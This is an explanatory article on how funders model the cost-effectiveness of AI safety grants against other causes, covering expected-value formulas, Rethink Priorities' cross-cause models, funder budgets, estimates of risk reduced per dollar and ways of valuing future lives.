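# Cost-effectiveness models for AI safety funding: comparing grants across causes and AI scenarios

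## What these models estimate and who uses them

Philanthropic funders can spend money on AI safety research, AI policy work, pandemic prevention or malaria nets. Cost-effectiveness models rank such options by how much good each does per dollar. Some compare AI safety with other causes, while others compare AI safety grants only with one another.

The results of these grants have no common unit. Field trials show roughly how many deaths a bed net prevents, but an AI policy grant aims to prevent a catastrophe that may never come, so even afterwards nobody can count what it prevented. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that builds cross-cause models, records the effects of global health funds in years of life saved, disability averted and income gained, of animal welfare funds in years of suffering avoided, and of catastrophic-risk funds in expected years of life saved. The modellers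 make these figures comparable only at a later step, by applying moral weights, which work as exchange rates between kinds of benefit. In May 2026 a year of human life had a weight of 1, but Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* now gives that weight to a human year lived with disability.

Most funders have avoided comparing grants across causes. Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2% of the resources that effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good) put into setting priorities in 2025 went to such comparisons. Funders usually divide their budgets between causes by rough judgement and then optimise within each one. Open Philanthropy, the largest AI safety funder, since renamed Coefficient Giving, used different measures for different causes, according to its *Glossary of Terms*. Its staff judged global health grants by how much they add to health or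 wellbeing, and catastrophic-risk grants by how much they lower the chance of an event that endangers billions of people. Ranking the two kinds of grant against each other requires deciding what a given reduction in that chance is worth.

### Basic concepts

Expected value is the average of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A grant with a one in a hundred chance of saving 10,000 lives has an expected value of 100 lives, the same as a grant that is certain to save 100. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, which opened the series containing its first cross-cause model, points out the awkward consequence that the option with the highest expected value may be very unlikely to work, because a larger payoff can always make up for a smaller probability. Many AI safety grants have a small chance of a very large payoff.

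Because the inputs are also uncertain, modellers often use Monte Carlo simulation. They run a model many times, drawing the inputs at random from probability distributions, and look at the spread of results. For example, 10,000 runs for a policy grant might show no effect in 9,900 and an enormous effect in the other 100, a split that the average alone would not show.

The marginal dollar is the next dollar given, on top of existing spending. If a research group already has the money for its salaries, the next dollar may buy computing time, and the model should then estimate the value of that computing time. Returns diminish when each extra dollar to a fund or project does less good than the one before. For example, if a fund backs its ten best applicants first, the next grant goes to a weaker applicant. Webster, in *Cross-Cause Fund*, gives this as the reason each additional dollar to a fund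 tends to have somewhat less impact. For the same reason, a fund's average past results will usually overstate what new money can do.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It includes a totalitarian regime permanently taking over the world, even if it killed few people, but not a pandemic that killed a billion people and left civilisation able to recover. Changes in this risk are small, so modellers express them in basis points. A basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 10% to 9.99%. With about eight billion people alive, one basis point of extinction risk equals 800,000 expected deaths.

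Health economists measure the harm from death and illness in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life, so a death that comes forty healthy years early counts as forty DALYs. Open Philanthropy valued averting a DALY at $100,000, so a charity that could avert one for $100 produced benefits worth 1,000 times its cost.

### The general formula

Nearly all the models are versions of one calculation:

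value per dollar = Σ P(s) × ΔP(good outcome | s) per dollar × V(s), summed over all scenarios s

An AI scenario *s* is one possible course of AI development, such as transformative AI (AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did) arriving early or late. P(s) is the probability of scenario *s*. The middle factor, the marginal influence, is how much the extra money changes the probability of a good outcome in that scenario. V(s), the stakes, is the difference in value between the good outcome and the bad one.

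The formula follows from the definition of expected value. Suppose a scenario ends well, with value G and probability p, or badly, with value B. Its expected value is pG + (1 − p)B. A grant that raises p by Δp adds Δp × (G − B), where G − B is the stakes. Averaging over the scenarios and dividing by the cost gives the formula above. This derivation simplifies by allowing only two outcomes per scenario and by treating the scenario probabilities as fixed. The second assumption fits poorly for a grant to campaign for slower AI development, because the grant's purpose is to change which scenario happens.

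Different people supply the three factors. The scenario probabilities come from forecasters or from the funder's own view of AI progress. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the programme's head says they expect transformative AI sooner than before, citing rapid progress in capabilities, the rise of coding agents, and AI companies' revenue growth. One team there now plans specifically for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while the others plan for a range of timelines.

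Estimates of a grant's marginal influence come from grantmakers, outside experts and sometimes the grantees, and no experiment measures it. Rethink Priorities consulted experts in its own network but still lists as uncertain how extinction risk is divided among AI, biological and nuclear causes, and how much particular interventions reduce that risk. Small changes in the division can shift large parts of its recommended allocation.

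The stakes depend partly on forecasts of the far future and partly on ethics, above all on whether to count only people alive now or future generations too. Modellers usually leave that ethical choice to the donor or show results for several answers side by side.

In an invented example, a $10 million research grant raises the chance of a good outcome by one in a million if transformative AI comes early, and by three in a million if it comes late and the research has time to mature. If the probabilities of early and late arrival are 40% and 60%, and eight billion lives are at stake in either case, the grant saves 3,200 + 14,400 = 17,600 expected lives, at about $570 each. If the probability of early arrival is 80%, the cost rises to about $890 per life. Even certainty about the timing would only move it to about $1,250 for early arrival or $420 for late. But if the estimates of the grant's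 effect on those chances are ten times too high, the true cost is ten times greater, and that error has no natural limit. Counting future generations could lower the cost by just as large a factor.

The same formula covers grants unrelated to AI, because an AI catastrophe would end their benefits early. In the May 2026 version of Rethink Priorities' model, assigning a 10% credence (degree of belief) to a near-term AI catastrophe lowered the score of every fund outside AI risk by 10%.

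### Four kinds of tool

Cross-cause simulations estimate every term in the formula for very different grants. Rethink Priorities released its Cross-Cause Cost-Effectiveness Model (CCM) in November 2023. Users set a distribution for each input and see the resulting distribution of cost-effectiveness. Its successor, the Cross-Cause Model, scores whole funds, whose grants pay for work such as providing malaria nets, stunning farmed shrimp before slaughter, and lobbying for AI regulation.

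Programme models compare programmes only within AI safety. If two programmes aim to prevent the same catastrophe, the stakes are the same for both, so the modeller can leave them out and compare more immediate results. The Center for AI Safety, a research and field-building nonprofit, compares its research and training programmes by the quality-adjusted research years (QARYs) they produce. A QARY is a year of safety research adjusted for the researcher's ability and the work's relevance. This method avoids having to assign a value to preventing extinction, but it cannot show whether any of the programmes is more cost-effective than malaria nets.

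Funders use estimates to make grant decisions by setting a bar, the lowest estimated cost-effectiveness or score at which they will make a grant. In November 2025, GiveWell, which recommends global health programmes, set its bar at eight times a fixed benchmark. Open Philanthropy ranked catastrophic-risk grants more coarsely, in five tiers, with tier 5 the lowest it was open to funding.

Allocation procedures combine the judgements of several people, or of several moral outlooks, into one division of the money. The best-known in AI safety is the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process. Each evaluator estimates how much good further money would do at each applicant, using marginal utility functions, and the funder specifies how far to defer to each evaluator. The choice of evaluators matters a good deal. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $1,607,000 for the Machine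 Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. The three evaluators on a track devoted to freedom accounted for $1,561,000 of this, and the six on the main track for $46,000.

These kinds of model overlap in practice. The Cross-Cause Model, for example, combines a simulation with an allocation procedure that divides a budget in steps of $2 million and lowers a fund's score after each step to reflect diminishing returns.

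### The funders and their spending

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, dominates AI safety funding. It mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In August 2026, it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, is a newcomer. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* promises at least $1 billion over a year, but the money covers life sciences, jobs, "AI resilience" and other programmes. The only AI safety totals for either organisation in 2026 are estimates in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a public digest of the field. The Longview estimate is twice the amount by which a total on Longview's website grew in the first half of the year.

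The Survival and Flourishing Fund organises grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and most of the money goes to AI risk. The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants to individuals and new projects. According to its parent organisation, EA Funds, it made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, worth just under $35 million in total. Tallinn's evaluators recommended about that much in 2025 alone. EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* announced the fund's end in August 2026. A successor, the Transformative AI Fund, starts with about $1 million.

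| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B expected | Technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $50M | about $350M (*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*) | All its giving in 2025; AI safety in 2026 |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | about $250M (*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*) | AI safety |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34.3M | $20M to $40M | All causes, mostly AI |
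| EA Funds (Long-Term Future Fund) | no recent payout report | about $3.7M left to distribute | All long-term causes, mostly AI |

Governments also fund some of this work. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which has £27 million for research on making AI systems follow human intent and has named its first 60 grantees.

On the global health side, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million in grants in 2025 and projects a total near or above $1 billion in 2026. Much of that increase comes from Coefficient Giving, which raised its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. Coefficient Giving is therefore committing roughly equal sums to AI safety and to GiveWell's programmes. Cross-cause models are designed to assess whether that ratio is a good one.

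More money may come from Anthropic's co-founders and employees. The seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) valued this pledge at $112 billion, at the price of the November share offering. Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and nobody knows which causes they will choose. Coefficient Giving is already spending faster in anticipation, arguing that organisations need time to hire and grow, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

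### Published and internal models

Anyone can inspect the models from Rethink Priorities. The CCM only provides information, and Rethink Priorities said at the start of the series in which it appeared that it was not defending a specific split of money between causes. A pooled fund does follow the allocation recommended by the Cross-Cause Model, but it has moved little money so far. Webster reports a first distribution of just over $700,000. Coefficient Giving committed about five hundred times as much to AI safety in a single month.

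Decisions about large sums depend on funders' internal judgement. Coefficient Giving's staff have long made back-of-the-envelope estimates of cost-effectiveness, but the organisation has been shortening its investigations, and a typical grant now needs the active approval of only one person besides the lead investigator. It approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety 12 days after the first conversation, which left little time for an elaborate model. Longview Philanthropy sends the reports on its private funds only to donors, which allows it to back confidential projects. When closing the Long-Term Future Fund, its lead wrote that its track record was "mostly a reflection of particular people's judgement", and gave this as a reason not to pass the name to a new team.

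The S-Process is partly transparent. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the procedure and the amount each track recommended, but three of the twelve evaluators in 2025 chose to stay anonymous, and Tallinn could adjust the final sums himself.

The funds receive few outside checks. Giving What We Can, which assesses grantmakers for ordinary donors, wanted to complete several assessments in catastrophic risk in 2026. Its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that it approached eight candidates and found one available and ready, a fund for nuclear weapons policy.

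The model builders also depend on the funders for money. Rethink Priorities has received grants from Coefficient Giving and Longview, and its model scores two of Longview's funds. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $166,000 for the team whose research underlies the model. Rethink Priorities discloses the Coefficient Giving and Longview grants and describes its analyses as independent. It also publishes its inputs, so a sceptical donor can at least adjust them and see whether the allocation changes.

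## How a grant is converted into a change in catastrophe risk

A sceptic checking the inputs for an AI safety grant should probably start with how much the grant changes the chance of a catastrophe. Rethink Priorities' CCM splits that figure into several components that users can adjust.

Rethink Priorities built the CCM mainly to show how a user's choice of inputs affects the spread of results. The model's intervention module estimates the effects of projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk. A separate module covers research into better projects in global health and animal welfare. The CCM evaluates AI safety research in the intervention module, as a direct attempt to prevent extinction. The team borrowed estimates for health charities from GiveWell and others and put a range around each, but had to build its estimate for existential risk from parts.

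### The steps of the calculation

To set the background risk, a user first divides the future into eras and gives each a fixed yearly probability of extinction. The team assumed that a project affects this risk for a few decades at most, so the later eras affect only the estimate of how long humanity lasts if it survives the present era.

An AI safety project doesn't reduce the risk of nuclear war, so the calculation uses only the part of the yearly risk that comes from AI. The user then sets the proportion of that part the project would remove if it worked. The defaults are low because the team found it implausible that even a billion-dollar project would remove much of the risk from any single threat.

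Most projects will not work, and some will do harm. The CCM's default AI megaproject, which costs $8 billion to $20 billion, has a 97.3% chance of having no effect. If it does have an effect, there is a 70% chance that it lowers the risk and a 30% chance that it raises it. The harm from a backfire is 30% as large as the benefit of a success. (This is 30% of the project's own benefit, so a backfire does not raise the total risk of extinction by 30%.) As a fraction of the full benefit, the expected effect is:

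0.027 × (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.01647

That is about 1.6%, which can be called the net chance of success. The whole calculation is then roughly:

expected reduction in risk = yearly risk × AI's share × proportional reduction × years of effect × net chance of success

As an invented example, suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 0.2% and half of it comes from AI. If a $100 million project succeeded, it would remove 1% of the AI risk for 20 years, lowering the total risk over that period by 0.02 percentage points, or 2 basis points. Multiplying by the project's net chance of success gives an expected reduction of about 0.033 basis points, or about 26,000 deaths averted among the eight billion people now alive. If each death averted saves 40 healthy years, the project averts about 10 DALYs per $1,000. Soon after its launch, the CCM gave 21 DALYs per $1,000 for a charity at GiveWell's funding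 bar and 2 for cash transfers to poor households. The hypothetical project falls between the two without counting any benefit to future generations.

The team preferred DALYs averted per $1,000 to the more familiar dollars per DALY because many simulated projects achieve nothing. A project that averts no DALYs has an infinite cost per DALY, and a single such run makes the average infinite.

Users have had trouble with the tool's definitions. For a small AI project, the tool gave a reduction in "absolute existential risk by a factor between 0.000001 and 0.000055". Read as an absolute change, this is 0.01 to 0.55 basis points. But the team also writes that it measures projects by the proportion of yearly risk they remove. If the numbers are proportions and the total risk is 10%, the absolute change would be ten times smaller.

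A second problem is what counts as "existential" risk. The CCM includes extinction and smaller catastrophes that kill many people, but it leaves out permanent outcomes as bad as extinction, such as a lasting AI-backed dictatorship. One commenter on the launch post put existential risk from all causes at perhaps 30%, and the part of that risk in which nobody is left to use the world's long-run resources at perhaps 0.1%. If those estimates are right, the model omits nearly all of the risk that a grant against AI takeover is meant to reduce.

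### Random success and failure

Rethink Priorities draws a project's success or failure at random in each run of its model. Runs in which the project succeeds get the full value, and the others get zero or a negative value. For a project with a 30% chance of failure, cutting every result by 30% would give the same average if failure were worth zero, but it would make the project look as if it always achieved 70% of its aim.

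At launch the CCM used 150,000 runs. With the default inputs for the AI megaproject, about 145,950 of these have no effect, 2,835 lower the risk and 1,215 raise it. Lowering the risk rarely prevents a catastrophe, because in most runs none would have happened anyway, and in some it happens despite the project. If success lowers the risk by 2 basis points, as in the invented example, the project prevents an extinction in fewer than one of the 150,000 runs on average.

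Averages from so few useful runs are unstable. But the method does show donors that their money will almost certainly change nothing, and scoring rules for risk-averse donors have to account for this.

One reader objected that every project has at least a slight effect, so an effect of exactly zero should have no probability. The team replied that zero means the project averted no disaster, even if it changed the odds. Projects also have side effects, such as paying salaries, but including them would add noise without changing the results much.

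### The chances of no effect and of backfire

For a donor who cares only about the expected effect, the 97.3% matters far more than the backfire settings. Lowering it to 73% would multiply the expected effect by ten, while making every backfire harmless would raise it by only 15%.

Readers of the launch post thought the default was too pessimistic, and one wrote that $8 billion should buy more than a 3% chance of success. The team replied that it was "somewhat bearish on the ability of money by itself to solve problems". If alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) is very hard, no amount of money may be enough. If it is easy, somebody will solve it without the grant. Between those cases, money could matter, but AI developers would still have to adopt the solution. The team conceded that a few billion dollars would probably change things, so it was also plausible to assume a higher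 chance of some effect and a lower chance that the effect is good.

This argument justifies a low number, but not 2.7% rather than 1% or 20%. Other work from the same organisation used much higher figures. In *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, Clatterbuck (2024) presented scenarios by her colleague Laura Duffy. The first, a fairly unfavourable one, gives a project a 20% chance of having any effect, more than seven times the CCM's default for its AI megaproject.

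Backfire matters more when good and bad effects are almost equally likely. With the CCM's defaults, the harm must be 2.3 times as large as the benefit to bring the expected effect to zero. In Duffy's first scenario, where an effect has a 55% chance of being good, the harm need only be 1.2 times as large. Clatterbuck concludes that a project with a very large potential benefit can beat other causes despite a decent chance of backfire, while a project with a more realistic benefit may not.

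Safety work could raise the risk of catastrophe. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) describe four problems that could make alignment efforts counterproductive, and they advise governments to specifically support alignment work that reduces accidents or misuse. Alignment also has commercial value, since a model that follows instructions is easier to sell, so a grant could speed up the development it was meant to make safe.

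In *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere (2026) points out that the rationality community, an online movement with an early interest in AI risk, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose success then drew in imitators with less concern for safety. He doubts that anyone can be sure the AI safety community has done more good than harm. In defense of new grants, he suggests that drawing attention to AI can do little further damage because everybody now knows it is powerful, but this addresses only one of the ways a grant could cause harm.

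The CCM draws each input independently, so it treats the chance of backfire as unrelated to everything else. Rethink Priorities warns that if projects were more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would have spread fastest through space, their expected value could be massively negative. Nobody has shown such a link, but the team notes that few people have looked for one.

### Published estimates of risk reduced per dollar

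Researchers often skip the separate steps and directly state how many basis points of existential risk $1 billion can remove. At 800,000 expected deaths per basis point, removing 1 basis point for $1 billion costs $1,250 per expected life saved. Sempere takes $5,000 as the rough cost of saving a life through global health work. AI safety work would match that at 0.25 basis points per $1 billion.

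| Estimate | Reported by | How people arrived at it | Basis points per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An effective risk-reduction project | Clatterbuck | Surveys of existential risk researchers | 0.1 to 10 |
| Answer from Linch, a forum user | Sempere | Gut feeling about the available grants | 1 to 10 |
| Median of several people's funding bars | Commenter on the CCM launch post | Collecting individual estimates | about 2 |
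| Default AI megaproject in the CCM | Commenter on the CCM launch post | Multiplying the default inputs | 3 to 7.5 |
| Technical AI safety research | Sempere | Dividing the field's effect by its cost | 0.8 to about 560 |

The survey range runs from less than half the rate needed to match global health work to forty times that rate, so it does not settle whether a typical project beats bed nets for a donor who counts only people alive today. Duffy's scenarios, which look ahead 120 to 180 years, gave a similar result. Clatterbuck reports that projects that reduce risk by less than about 1.5 basis points per $1 billion were roughly comparable to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, and that projects well above this rate were 10 to 50 times better.

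The CCM figure comes from a reader who multiplied the model's default inputs and got a 0.6% reduction in risk over the next century for $8 billion to $20 billion. Sempere converts this to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point, which appears to be a mistake. A reduction of 0.6 percentage points is 60 basis points, so each basis point costs $130 million to $330 million, equivalent to 3 to 7.5 basis points per $1 billion. The reader also left out backfires and treated every effect as a success. Correcting for both nearly halves the reduction, to between 1.6 and 4.1 basis points per $1 billion. If the 0.6% is a proportion of the existing risk, the reduction is smaller still.

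Sempere's own estimate works from the top down. He guesses that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2%, that it has 300 to 10,000 members, that each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year, and that they have worked for three to seven years on average. This gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduced, with a median of $27 million. He prefers to start from the whole field because one researcher's effect is too small to have intuitions about. SoGive, which commissioned the work, suspected that the field was smaller, had done more good, and had cost more per person than he assumed. Sempere counts only the field's possible benefits, despite his doubts about whether it has helped overall. His method also gives an average for past work, and new money may do less per dollar.

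The mean of his simulations depends heavily on the unit. In dollars per basis point, it is $94 billion, because a few runs with almost no effect have enormous costs per basis point. Averaging the same runs in basis points per dollar gives a mean equivalent to about $7 million per basis point.

Most of the estimates in the table overlap at a few basis points per $1 billion, but this is weak evidence that they are right, because they come from a small group of people who read one another's work. Sempere mentions an unpublished set of prices for effective altruism projects whose creator worked backwards from Linch's answer, so later estimates can be based on an early guess.

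Some published figures in dollars per basis point estimate how much a basis point of risk reduction is worth, rather than what it costs. Open Philanthropy once valued saving the world at $200 trillion, which is $20 billion per basis point. Another forum user put the value of a basis point at $3.5 billion, and Sempere's own earlier estimate was upwards of $70 billion. Funders should not treat these values as prices to pay. Sempere gives the example of his headphones, which he valued at $6,000 or more for their effect on his work and mood. Excellent headphones cost less than $500, so he had no reason to pay more. A funder choosing among AI safety grants should likewise look for the cheapest basis points available.

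Newer work has done little to narrow the range. Sempere posted his figures in July 2026 but had produced them a few years earlier. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses a value of life at which a person would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For a country of 340 million people, that value of life makes a one-basis-point reduction in risk worth $340 billion. But how much a government should spend still depends on how effective the spending is.

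*What is the expected value of working on AI safety* describes a recent online calculator, which assumes that each doubling of all the safety research ever done removes 5% of the remaining risk. The figure comes from a forum comment that suggested 5% to 10%, and according to the article, nobody has measured it. Depending on this assumption, a field of about 1,100 researchers lowers the risk of AI catastrophe by 0.03 to 3 percentage points. Sempere's guess for the field's effect covers a similarly wide range.

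The doubling rule builds in diminishing returns. Suppose the risk is 10%, past spending comes to $1 billion, and research effort rises in line with spending. The next doubling costs $1 billion and removes 50 basis points of risk. The one after that costs $2 billion and removes 47.5, or about 24 per $1 billion. Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend more than $1 billion on AI safety in 2026, so under this rule an estimate made even two years ago would overstate how much new money reduces risk.

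### What evidence could support a figure

Sempere reviews the possible sources of evidence and finds that most can't be obtained. A randomised trial of a grant's effect on catastrophe risk would need several copies of the world. Even a trial that measured a nearer outcome, such as whether lobbying leads to a safety law, would have too few cases to show much. Training programmes are easier to test. A researcher could compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one, and combine the results over several years of intake.

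A study like that could show whether a programme produces more safety researchers. Other evidence could show whether their work gets published and whether AI companies use it. The chance that a grant has any effect depends partly on these steps, and funders could know much more about them than they do. But funders can only use judgement to estimate how much adopted research changes the risk of extinction.

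Credit is also hard to divide. If a safety technique needed a funder, a research group and a company willing to use it, each could claim that nothing would have happened without them, and adding up their claims would count the benefit three times. Shapley values, from game theory, divide the credit by averaging what each participant adds across every order in which the participants could have joined. Nobody can calculate them for existential risk, so Sempere suggests the crude substitute of lowering the estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps the result depends on.

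A grant's effect also depends on what other funders would have done. If Coefficient Giving would have funded a project anyway, a smaller donor's grant to it achieves only what Coefficient Giving does with the money it saves. Rethink Priorities says its current model leaves out such effects because there is little data on what funders would otherwise have done. It also points out that policy grants depend on one another. One clumsy campaign could damage the prospects of every other group lobbying the same government, whereas a failed health project in one country rarely harms another elsewhere.

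### Dividing the risk among causes

A project's effect is the proportion of AI risk it removes multiplied by the size of that risk, and forecasters disagree about the size as well. One commenter on the CCM launch post cited a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1%, and experts put it at 6%. Using 6% instead of 1% makes every project against extinction six times as valuable per dollar, at least for its effects before 2100.

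The split of total risk between AI, biology and nuclear war affects how these projects rank. Suppose a modeller assigns 80% of the total to AI, 15% to biology and 5% to nuclear war, and then moves five points from AI to nuclear war. The value of AI projects falls by about 6%, but the value of nuclear projects doubles. A small error in the shares therefore distorts the estimates for the smaller risks most. The Cross-Cause Model amplifies the effect on allocations because it distributes money in $2 million steps, each going to the funds that score best at that point. A fund just behind the leaders could go from receiving nothing to receiving a good part of the budget.

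The categories also overlap. If a terrorist uses an AI system to design a virus, the deaths could count as AI risk or biological risk, and either better safeguards on AI models or better vaccines might prevent them. A modeller who counts the deaths in only one category gives no credit to projects in the other that might prevent them.

Smaller catastrophes also complicate the comparison. A user of the CCM noticed that its default project against natural disasters scored about as well per dollar as the two AI projects, even though natural disasters are very unlikely to cause extinction. Rethink Priorities explained that much of the value of its default natural disaster and biological projects over the next thousand years came from preventing relatively small disasters, and saw nothing obviously wrong with that. The value of such projects depends less on extinction risk than on how often ordinary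 disasters happen, for which there is far better evidence.

### The charge that the numbers are invented

The user who noticed the natural disaster result concluded that the default inputs deserved very little trust, and the team agreed. It had planned to supply numbers that reflected the best evidence and expert opinion, but its members could not agree on them, so it published the defaults only as starting points. Another commenter objected that many users would keep the defaults, including the people the organisation most wanted to influence. The team called this a fair criticism and suggested offering several sets of defaults to represent different views.

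The main defence of explicit guesses is that funders cannot avoid guessing. Rethink Priorities argues that informal reasoning often hides the same problems a model has and adds new ones. If a donor cares only about people alive today, choosing an AI safety project over bed nets makes sense only if the project removes more than about 0.25 basis points of risk per $1 billion, even if the donor never estimates that figure. Writing the number down lets others dispute it. Sempere adds that the usual alternative, a checklist of scores, is also flawed because a project that scores twice as high is not necessarily twice as valuable.

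This is a good argument against pretending to do without numbers, but it gives no reason to believe any particular number. Rethink Priorities warns that a probability distribution may give "a false sense of confidence" when people have no idea where to set its limits. In its later model, the organisation also adjusts for some funds estimating their own results more cautiously than others, so that honest funds do not lose out. That seems fair, but it adds another judgement that nobody can check against results.

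A funder can avoid some of the difficulty by asking only whether a project clears a threshold. Sempere proposes three, each a cost per basis point of risk removed. The lowest is about $5 million, the cost if the people trying to reduce existential risk spent all their money, which he puts at $3 billion to $15 billion, and brought the risk to zero. He would enthusiastically fund anything that cheap. The highest is about $3 billion, based on tens of millions of people working for decades to prevent an otherwise certain catastrophe, and he would reject anything more expensive. The middle threshold is the median cost of technical AI safety research, $27 million. If a project costs more than that, he argues, a funder might as well pay for more of that research instead. The highest threshold is more than 500 times the lowest, and the CCM's default AI project falls between them but costs more than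 the $27 million median.

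## How the value of preventing catastrophe is calculated

A funder needs to know both what it costs to reduce existential risk by a basis point and what that reduction is worth. The value depends mostly on how far into the future the modeller counts benefits.

The simplest calculation counts only people alive today. If eight billion people have 40 years left on average, lowering the chance of immediate extinction by one basis point is worth:

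0.0001 × 8 billion × 40 = 32 million life-years

Extinction would also mean that nobody is born later. If the population would otherwise stay at eight billion for a thousand years, the same basis point is worth:

0.0001 × 8 billion × 1,000 = 800 million life-years

The table adds two time horizons and shows the cost per life-year of a $1 billion project that reduces the risk of catastrophe by one basis point. The calculations assume that the catastrophe would happen today and that humanity would otherwise survive the whole period.

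| Who counts | Assumed future | Life-years per basis point | Cost per life-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8 billion people with 40 years left | 32 million | $31 |
| Everyone in the next century | 8 billion people at all times | 80 million | $12.50 |
| Everyone in the next thousand years | 8 billion people at all times | 800 million | $1.25 |
| Everyone, with settlement of space | 10²⁴ lives of 80 years | 8 × 10²¹ | about $10⁻¹³ |

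The figure of 10²⁴ expected future lives comes from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. The economists Alexandrie and Eden also use it in *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2023). A population of ten billion on Earth for a billion years would produce only about 10¹⁷ lives, so the estimate makes sense only if humanity spreads far beyond Earth or finds some other way to live in vast numbers.

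The choice of time horizon can reverse a ranking. At $5,000 per life saved and 40 years per life, bed nets cost $125 per life-year. An AI safety project at the bottom of the survey range that Clatterbuck reported removes 0.1 basis points of risk per $1 billion. If only living people count, the project costs about $310 per life-year, or 2.5 times as much as bed nets. Over a thousand years, it costs $12.50 per life-year, a tenth as much as bed nets.

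The choice is partly ethical. The lower rows are based on the view, described in the forum post *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, that creating a person who lives 50 happy years is just as good as giving 50 more happy years to somebody already alive. Many people reject this. On some "person-affecting" views, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody who exists, so only the first row matters.

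### Counting only people alive today

In Jones's model, which counts only living people, a typical American divides each year's income between consumption and work to reduce a one-time risk of extinction, which either strikes or passes after ten years. His main assumptions are:

- The risk is 1% if nobody spends anything on it.
- Spending can remove at most half of the risk.
- Spending equal to one year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.
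- A typical American's remaining life is worth $10 million, about 180 times yearly consumption per person.

Jones lowers the value of a life to account for the years people would live before the catastrophe. A 40-year-old with 40 years left will have only 30 left in ten years, so the $10 million becomes $7.5 million. The same correction would reduce the 32 million life-years in the first row of the table to 24 million for a catastrophe ten years away.

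With these inputs, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best level falls to 5.9% if only a fifth of the risk is removable, and to zero if the starting risk is 0.1%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn from wide ranges, such as a starting risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of runs, essentially because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

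Jones adds one future generation the size of the present population, and values each of its lives at twice the remaining life of today's 40-year-old. This triples the stakes, but the best level of spending only rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP, because each extra dollar removes less risk and takes away consumption that people value more. A ranking of causes has no such offset, so tripling the stakes makes every project against extinction three times as valuable per dollar compared with bed nets.

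Jones's model suggests that rich countries spend far too little on AI risk, even by selfish standards, if the spending works as he assumes. His results do not show that a donor should choose AI safety over bed nets, which easily pass the same test. If a life is worth $10 million, saving one for $5,000 is worth 2,000 times its cost.

### A thousand years and the settlement of space

Rethink Priorities set the CCM to stop at a thousand years by default and to cap the population at what the Earth can support. The team chose this cutoff because the further future is so uncertain. Users can extend the cutoff as far as they like, and the model then assumes humanity eventually leaves the solar system and settles space at a constant speed in every direction.

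The population at any time depends on the density of inhabitable star systems, the number of people in each, and the speed at which settlers spread. After *t* years at speed *v*, settlers have filled a sphere of radius *vt*. Its volume, and so the number of people, is proportional to v³t³. Adding up the population each year until extinction at time *T* gives total life-years proportional to v³T⁴.

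Doubling the number of people in each system therefore doubles the value of survival, but doubling the speed of expansion multiplies it by eight, and doubling the time until extinction multiplies it by sixteen. Expansion speed and time until extinction are also among the most uncertain inputs. Nobody knows whether people can settle other star systems, or what might destroy a civilisation that has lasted a thousand years. The team found that the other inputs, including the value of each life, made little difference by comparison.

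A user who allows almost any chance of fast expansion, however small, will get an extremely high average for projects to prevent extinction. The CCM's average is already unstable at 150,000 runs. With a long future switched on, it swings between positive and negative, because a few runs in which the project saves or destroys a vast civilisation outweigh all the rest. The team needed billions of runs to get a stable figure.

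The CCM draws its inputs independently, so it leaves out a likely link between expansion and survival. A civilisation spread over thousands of star systems should be harder to destroy than one on a single planet, which would make fast expansion more valuable than the CCM shows.

### The time of perils

The thousand-year calculation assumed that humanity survives the whole period once it avoids today's catastrophe. If there is a constant risk of extinction *r* every year, the expected number of future years is:

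(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r ≈ 1/r

A yearly risk of 0.2% gives an expected future of about 500 years, and a risk of 0.01% gives about 10,000. In the thousand-year example, a lasting risk of 0.2% a year would reduce the value of removing one basis point of risk from 800 million life-years to about 345 million.

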